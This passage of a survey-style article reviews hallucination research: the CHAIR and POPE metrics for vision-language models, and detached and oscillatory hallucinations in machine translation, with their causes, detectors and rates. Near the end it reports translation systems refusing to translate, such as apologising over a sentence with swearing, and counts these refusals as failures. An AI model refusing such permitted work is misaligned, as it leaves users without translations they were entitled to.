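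These rates are much higher than those of 2018, when TopDown had a CHAIRₛ of 8.4%, but TopDown's captions were about nine words long, and a detailed description can run to 90 words or more. If each object mentioned has an independent 10.9% chance of being absent from the image (the CHAIRᵢ of Qwen2.5-VL-32B), a caption that mentions three objects has a 29% chance of containing a hallucination, and one that mentions eight has a 60% chance. CHAIRₛ would double even though the model was just as reliable about each object. A difference in the number of objects mentioned may explain why the larger Qwen2.5-VL model has almost twice the CHAIRₛ of the smaller one but a similar CHAIRᵢ.

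Scores from different papers are hard to compare for the same reason. Jeong and colleagues report a CHAIRₛ of 52.6% for LLaVA-1.5, while *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) reports 20.4%, most likely because their settings differ. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026), for instance, also uses 500 images and asks for detail, but limits each description to 140 tokens.

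The language prior still seems to cause many of the errors. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-3B describe 5,000 images, and found that the words for absent objects depended significantly less on the image than the words for real ones. Hallucinations also still cluster late in the text. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared detectors that look for signs of hallucination inside the model with a rule that ignores both the image and the words and treats later objects as more suspect. They measured how often each method rates a hallucinated object as more suspect than a real one, so guessing scores 50%. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the best detector scored 83.4% and the rule 83.2%. The gap was wider on Qwen3-VL-8B, where the best detector scored 79.3% and the rule 73.9%.

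### Criticisms and replacements

CHAIR has well-known faults, but nothing has replaced it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, does not describe any single measure as standard and says researchers usually report CHAIR alongside other measures.

CHAIR's dependence on caption length became obvious with the first vision-language models. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave five models two instructions that mean nearly the same: "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". Under the second, mPLUG-Owl's average caption grew from 36 words to 99, and its CHAIRₛ rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. LLaVA had a lower CHAIRᵢ than MultiModal-GPT under the first instruction but a higher one under the second. Rohrbach and colleagues had found no obvious link between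 length and hallucination, but the captions they studied were all fairly short.

Li and colleagues proposed POPE, a test in which the model answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" instead of writing a caption. Half of the questions are about objects in the image. The rest are about absent objects, which are chosen at random, because they are common in the whole collection, or because they often appear with something in the image. Questions about this last group are harder. In the random version, LLaVA answered "yes" to 95% of the questions and got only 54% right, compared with 50% for random guessing. Chen, Sun and colleagues reported that the later LLaVA-1.5 reached 83.2% on random objects and 78.9% on the hardest ones.

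POPE removes the effect of caption length and needs no list of synonyms, but it tests answers to questions rather than captions. A model may correctly say there is no fork when asked, and still mention one when describing the dinner.

A model can also lower its CHAIR score by naming fewer objects, and *OVFact* (2025) points out that a caption with no objects has nothing for CHAIR to penalize. When Jeong and colleagues applied an existing method, PAI, to LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIRₛ fell from 52.6% to 42.4%, but the share of real objects that the model named also fell, from 77.3% to 67.1%. The two versions of CHAIR can also move in opposite directions. When Jeong and colleagues removed a limit from their own method, the model sometimes repeated the same objects until it ran out of space. CHAIRₛ improved from 44.8% to 39.2%, while CHAIRᵢ worsened from 12.7% to 29.7%. For these reasons, they report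 a model's hallucination rates together with how many real objects it names.

CHAIR misses any hallucinated object that is not on its list of 80 object types. It can also report a hallucination where there is none, because it matches words without regard to context and can mistake the colour orange for the fruit. Chen, Yang and colleagues removed "orange" from their main results for this reason.

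Two replacements use a large language model to read the caption instead of a fixed list:

- **ALOHa**, from Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, extracts the objects from a caption and scores how similar each one is in meaning to the objects in reference captions and detections. It found 13.6% more hallucinated objects than CHAIR on a set of MSCOCO captions, and 30.8% more on a collection with a wider range of objects. In an example on the *ALOHa* (2024) project page, it catches an absent baseball player and bat that CHAIR misses, and does not penalize a "catcher" that the caption mentions only as a possibility.
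- **OpenCHAIR**, from Ben-Kish and Yanuka (2024), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, uses artificial images. As *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) explains, an image generator produces them along with captions that cover a wide variety of objects, and a language model then judges which objects in a new caption are hallucinations.

ALOHa pairs each object in the caption with one reference object, and *OVFact* argues that it therefore needs an exhaustive and precise list of references. Even with the synonym list replaced, somebody still has to establish what is in the picture first. Rohrbach and colleagues met the same problem with the dining table.

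CHAIR also checks only whether an object is present. If a caption describes a red umbrella as blue, or puts a cat under a table when it is on top, CHAIR does not count an error. AMBER, a 2023 benchmark, covers these cases with 7,628 questions about attributes and 1,664 about relations, and has another 4,924 about whether an object exists. It also scores free descriptions with a measure called CHAIR, but this version uses AMBER's own vocabulary and images. Jeong and colleagues warn against equating the two measures. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 3.7% on AMBER's version and 15.6% on the original CHAIRᵢ.

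## Detached and oscillatory translations: causes, detection and frequency, 2019 to 2026

Lee and colleagues altered input sentences to induce hallucinations. From 2019, other researchers studied natural hallucinations, which occur when the input is unaltered. These are rare in ordinary text, so researchers first looked for them in text on subjects that the system's training data did not cover, where they are common.

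### Unfamiliar subjects

Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English systems on medical text and tested them on software documentation, the Koran, law and film subtitles. The neural system translated a German sentence meaning "But be subtle about it" as a sentence about pharmacokinetics in patients with renal impairment.

They compared the neural system with an older statistical one, which translates phrase by phrase and has an explicit mechanism for covering the whole source. On the unfamiliar text the two had almost the same average BLEU score, 11.7 for the neural system and 11.8 for the statistical one. The lead author then rated 100 sentences of each kind without knowing which system had produced them, and counted a translation as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent:

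| | Statistical system | Neural system | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, medical text | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Hallucinations, unfamiliar text | 4% | 35% | 2% |
| All inadequate translations, unfamiliar text | 57% | 84% | not given |

Müller and colleagues describe the statistical output as mostly adequate but not fluent, and the neural output as mostly fluent but not adequate. "Adequate" is relative here, since more than half of the statistical translations also failed, though usually visibly. On the Koran, only 2% of the statistical translations were fluent, compared with 36% of the neural ones, so a reader who knew no German would have had much less warning of a bad translation from the neural system.

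The test sentences were translatable, since a neural system trained on all five kinds of text averaged 35.4 BLEU on the same four test sets. Müller and colleagues argue that nothing forces a neural system to cover the source, so the decoder can ignore an encoding unlike those from training. Training the model to also reconstruct the source from its translation reduced hallucinations from 35% to 29%.

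### Exposure bias

Training may make the decoder rely too much on its own earlier output. During training, the model predicts each token of a human translation from the correct preceding tokens. When it translates a new sentence, the preceding tokens are its own and may be wrong. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Because the model was trained only on correct beginnings, it may continue a bad one fluently instead of translating the source sentence.

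Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this idea by training their own models on the same medical text and running them on the same unfamiliar texts. They continued the training with a method that avoids exposure bias, minimum risk training. The model samples four translations ỹ of each source x, and the algorithm compares each with the reference y and minimizes the expected loss:

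risk = Σ P(ỹ | x) × (1 − BLEU(ỹ, y))

The sum runs over the four samples, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one. Because the model generates the samples, training now includes the model's mistakes.

With ordinary training, two versions of the model hallucinated on 35% and 33% of the unfamiliar sentences, but on only 2% and 1% of the medical ones. Minimum risk training lowered the rates on unfamiliar sentences to 29% and 26%. It barely changed BLEU on medical text, so a developer who tested only on that text would have seen little benefit. Exposure bias therefore seems to be one cause of hallucination, but about four-fifths of the hallucinations remained.

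Wang and Sennrich also compared the probability the model gave to a correct translation with the probability it gave to a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar text, the correct translation was clearly more likely only for the first few tokens. After that the two were about equally likely, so the model barely penalized a hallucination beyond its opening words.

This may explain why beam search made hallucinations more common here than greedy decoding did, although it made them less common in Lee and colleagues' perturbation test. The rate was 27–28% with greedy decoding, 33–35% with a beam of four and 37–39% with a beam of 50. A wide beam keeps more poor openings, and some of them later score higher than the correct translation.

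A less demanding remedy is to replace some of the correct preceding tokens with random ones during training, so that the model learns to continue from faulty beginnings. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes this as possibly the simplest way to reduce exposure bias, and replaced 10% of tokens in its experiments.

### Detached and oscillatory hallucinations

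By 2021 the word covered several kinds of failure, and Raunak and colleagues proposed the classification that most later translation research has followed. They separated hallucinations under perturbation from natural hallucinations, and divided the natural ones in two:

- A **detached hallucination** is fluent but completely inadequate. A German sentence about the need for rigorous checks became "blood alone moves the wheel of history", followed by a remark on the privilege of fighting.
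- An **oscillatory hallucination** is inadequate and repeats a sequence of words. A sentence about a factory reaching 30 million pizzas in 1995 became a sentence about the United States in which "has been in the" appears three times.

Detached and oscillatory translations correspond to two of Lee and colleagues' four kinds of output. Raunak and colleagues excluded the other two, text copied from the source and text that ends too early, as separate problems.

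### Memorized sentences

Raunak and colleagues suspected that a small change is most likely to break the translation of a sentence that the model has memorized. To measure memorization, they trained ten models on different random subsets of 160,000 German-English sentence pairs, each containing about 101,000. The memorization value of a pair is

average score of models trained with it − average score of models trained without it

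where the score measures how closely the model's translation matches the reference. A high value means that the models translate the sentence well only if they have seen it. One of the most memorized sentences was "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", with the reference "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble".

They then took the 100 most memorized sentences and 100 random ones, and inserted 30 common words, one at a time, at the beginning of each. Of the memorized sentences, 51 hallucinated at least once, producing 431 hallucinations in at most 3,000 attempts, or about 14%. Only one random sentence hallucinated, and it did so once.

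The size of the gap depends on the score. The figures above use overlap in short sequences of characters. With BLEU the counts were 42 and 2, and with a coarse measure that credits only exact matches with the whole reference, they were 8 and 4. Models seldom match a whole reference exactly, so the coarse measure is probably bad at identifying memorized sentences. The result comes from one small collection of text and concerns only sentences from the training data.

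### Wrong pairs in the training data

Natural hallucinations need another explanation, since nobody has disturbed the input. Raunak and colleagues proposed that they come from training pairs in which the "translation" does not translate the source, a common fault in text that programs collect from the web. They added 21,000 such pairs to the 160,000 good ones, arranged them in different patterns, and tested each model on the same 21 German sentences:

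| Wrong pairs added | Oscillatory outputs | Exact copies of training text | BLEU on the ordinary test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 33.65 |
| 21 sources, each with 1,000 different translations | 16 of 21 (76%) | 0 | 34.03 |
| 21,000 sources that share 21 translations | 1 of 21 (5%) | 8 of 21 (38%) | 33.26 |
| 21,000 sources, each with its own translation | 0 | 0 | 33.75 |

In the second row, the test sentences are the 21 repeated sources. A model trained on 1,000 unrelated translations of the same source cannot learn which one to produce. Its most probable output at each step is a common word, which may be why it repeats phrases such as "has been in the". In the third row, the test sentences were not in the training data, yet for eight of them the model produced a translation that it had memorized from other sources.

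Each sentence accounts for almost five percentage points, so the percentages are rough. From English to German, the main figures were lower: 10 of 21 outputs were oscillatory and 2 of 21 were copies. The order was the same, which supports the link between noise pattern and hallucination type. BLEU on the ordinary test set stayed between 33.3 and 34.0, so it barely reflected the problem.

The damage can also spread to new models, because developers often train them on an existing model's translations. When Raunak and colleagues retranslated their training text with the model trained on clean data, an automatic detector found 120 likely hallucinations, up from 41 in the original text. It found 688 when they used the model from the third row.

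### Finding hallucinations in ordinary translations

All of these studies made hallucinations more common than normal. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, searched for them in ordinary translations. They trained a German-to-English model on clean news-translation data and had it translate about 1.3 million unseen sentences. Various detectors picked out suspicious translations, and professional translators labelled 3,415 of them.

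Even among the translations that the detectors had selected as suspicious, 60% were correct, while 1,073 contained lesser errors and 294 (9%) were hallucinations. Because of this selection, the 9% is not a natural rate. Earlier work on familiar subjects had reported rates of 0.2–2%, and Guerreiro and colleagues expected the natural rate in their own data to be near the bottom of that range.

Many fluent hallucinations turned out to keep some connection with the source, so the study split the detached type:

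- 118 were **fully detached**. A sentence about moving into a room and admiring the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."
- 90 were **strongly detached**. A complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm became a description of a hotel in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station.
- 86 were oscillatory.

The translators agreed closely on which outputs were fully detached or oscillatory (0.89 and 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on which were strongly detached (0.45). It is a matter of judgment how much of the source an output must preserve to count as a bad translation rather than a hallucination.

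The phrase about friendly staff also appeared in the translation of a sentence about mobile phones, which suggests that the model had learned it from hotel reviews. Only 4 of the 44 distinct, fully detached outputs copied a training translation exactly, though many of the others contained long stretches of training text. Copying whole sentences, as in Raunak and colleagues' noise experiment, is therefore only part of the explanation.

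The best detector that needed no reference translation was also the simplest. It averages the log-probability that the model assigned to each of the L tokens in its own output:

sequence score = (1/L) × Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

A low score means the model was unsure. This detector performed about as well as COMET, a neural quality measure that uses a human reference translation. A version of COMET without the reference found fewer than half as many hallucinations, because it did not score them lower than milder errors. Counting repeated phrases gave no false alarms but caught only 32 of the 86 oscillatory outputs. Heavy attention to the end-of-sentence token, which researchers had treated as a sign of hallucination, mostly flagged correct translations.

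Numerical scores for the same dataset come from Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*. The scale is the one used above for detectors of hallucinated objects, on which guessing scores 50%:

| Detector | All types | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence score | 83.4% | 95.6% | 80.2% | 71.1% |
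| Attention, compared with normal patterns | 87.2% | 96.6% | 78.9% | 85.7% |
| CometKiwi, a model that estimates quality | 87.0% | 87.8% | 81.8% | 93.0% |
| LaBSE, a model that compares meaning across languages | 91.7% | 98.9% | 89.7% | 84.6% |

The sequence score was thus outperformed within the year. A threshold that caught 90% of the hallucinations would also have flagged 59% of the other translations, compared with 27% for LaBSE. The score may do worse on unfamiliar subjects, where Wang and Sennrich's model gave unrelated sentences nearly the same probability as correct ones.

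Low confidence did point to a remedy. Guerreiro and colleagues generated ten alternatives for each of 200 flagged translations by randomly switching off parts of the network, and kept the one that a quality model rated highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and hallucinations fell to a third of their earlier number. In most cases the model could translate the sentence but had gone wrong on the original attempt. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to fix, which fits the evidence that the training data contributes to them.

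### Languages with little training data

Results from a single German-English model are weak evidence about a service that offers 100 languages. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* tested the M2M-100 family, three models with 418 million to 12 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text. It counted a translation as a hallucination when automatic detectors found either that the source text had very little influence on it or that it was heavily repetitive.

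Hallucination rates ranged from zero to 0.025% for language pairs with plenty of training data, while the three models' averages were 11% to 15% for pairs with little. The medians for those pairs were 1.4% to 2.9%, so a few pairs with very high rates account for much of the average. The middle-sized model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations from Romanian to Armenian and from Afrikaans to Zulu.

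The middle-sized model hallucinated more often when translating out of English (4.1%) than into it (2.3%). This is what one would expect if the decoder matters most, since a model trained on little Tamil has to generate it when translating from English. More than one in eight of the Tamil hallucinations contained toxic language, and the researchers found exact matches for toxic hallucinations in the web text behind the training data.

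Detached hallucinations were more common for language pairs with little data, and oscillatory ones dominated elsewhere. SMaLL100, a smaller model, had an average hallucination rate of only 2.4% on the pairs with little data. It had learned from the largest M2M model, but with equal amounts of text for each language pair and a decoder of 3 layers instead of 12. The study suggests that the weaker decoder has to rely more on the encoder, and therefore on the source.

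The M2M models hallucinated no more on medical text than on Wikipedia. They had been trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs from the web, which probably included plenty of medical text. This fits the finding of Müller and colleagues, whose system failed on text unlike its training data.

### Translation by large language models

The same study tested ChatGPT in March 2023 on sentences with small errors. When ChatGPT failed, it answered in the wrong language, added material or did not translate at all, but it produced none of the loops that were frequent in the older systems. In one case it replied that the sentence was in English and so "there is no way to translate it to Vietnamese".

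Language models still produce loops, however. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) used ALMA-7B-R, a version of Meta's Llama 2 adapted for translation, to translate about half a million English news sentences into each of five languages. They flagged hallucinations with an automatic measure of meaning. Depending on the language, 58% to 86% of the flagged hallucinations were oscillatory.

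ALMA's average hallucination rate was 0.127%, ranging from 0.01% for German to 0.46% for Chinese. NLLB-3.3B, a conventional multilingual system, had a rate of 1.74%, almost 14 times as high, but 93% of its hallucinations were in Chinese. Across the other four languages, NLLB produced 2,914 hallucinations, less than four times ALMA's 802.

To reduce the rate further, Tang and colleagues collected thousands of ALMA's hallucinations and paired each with a better translation of the same sentence, also from ALMA. They then trained the model to prefer the better one. Leaving out a scaling factor, the loss for each pair is

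−log σ(β × log [p(good | x) / p(bad | x)]) − log p(good | x)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The first term widens the gap between the two translations, and the second makes the good translation itself more likely. Both were necessary. With only the first, the rate rose to 3.6%, almost entirely because of Russian. With both, it fell to 0.005%. Mixing in ordinary training examples kept general quality close to its earlier level.

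The same detector was used to select the training examples and measure the improvement, which could exaggerate the improvement, although a separate count of repeated phrases also fell. The rates also depend heavily on the detector's threshold. With a looser one, ALMA's rate was 1.07% before the extra training and 0.27% after it. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these figures are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

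Translation companies now see failures that the 2021 classification did not cover. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, describe those found at Language Weaver, a commercial provider. They keep the oscillatory and detached types, but count refusals, such as an apology for not translating a sentence that contains swearing, as detached. They also add two milder types. A **partially detached** output contains a chunk of extra text, often an introduction such as "Translation into Italian:". A **minimally detached** output is correct except for a word or two. In their example, the English source contains "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation names the country as North Korea.

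That addition may well be true, and a human translator might make it deliberately, but it could be politically sensitive. It is more like Rohrbach and colleagues' bench example than the Maori prophecy, because deleting it would leave a sound translation. Vasileva and Sim found that LaBSE, the best detector in the 2022 comparison, was inadequate for detecting such additions. They tried flagging any two or three consecutive words that match nothing in the source, but this still misses single-word additions.

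Other papers have widened the term further. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) includes a changed number, name, date or negation, whereas Guerreiro, Voita and Martins had excluded mistranslated names because they were still attempts at translation. *Finding the Translation Switch* counts output in the wrong language. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025) examines words that language models make up when translating into Irish, which are neither detached sentences nor loops.

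Tang and colleagues' detector identifies severe failures by scoring the similarity of whole sentences, so it would probably not flag the North Korea sentence. A rate of 0.005% means that the model almost never loses the source altogether, but it doesn't measure how often the model adds a plausible word.
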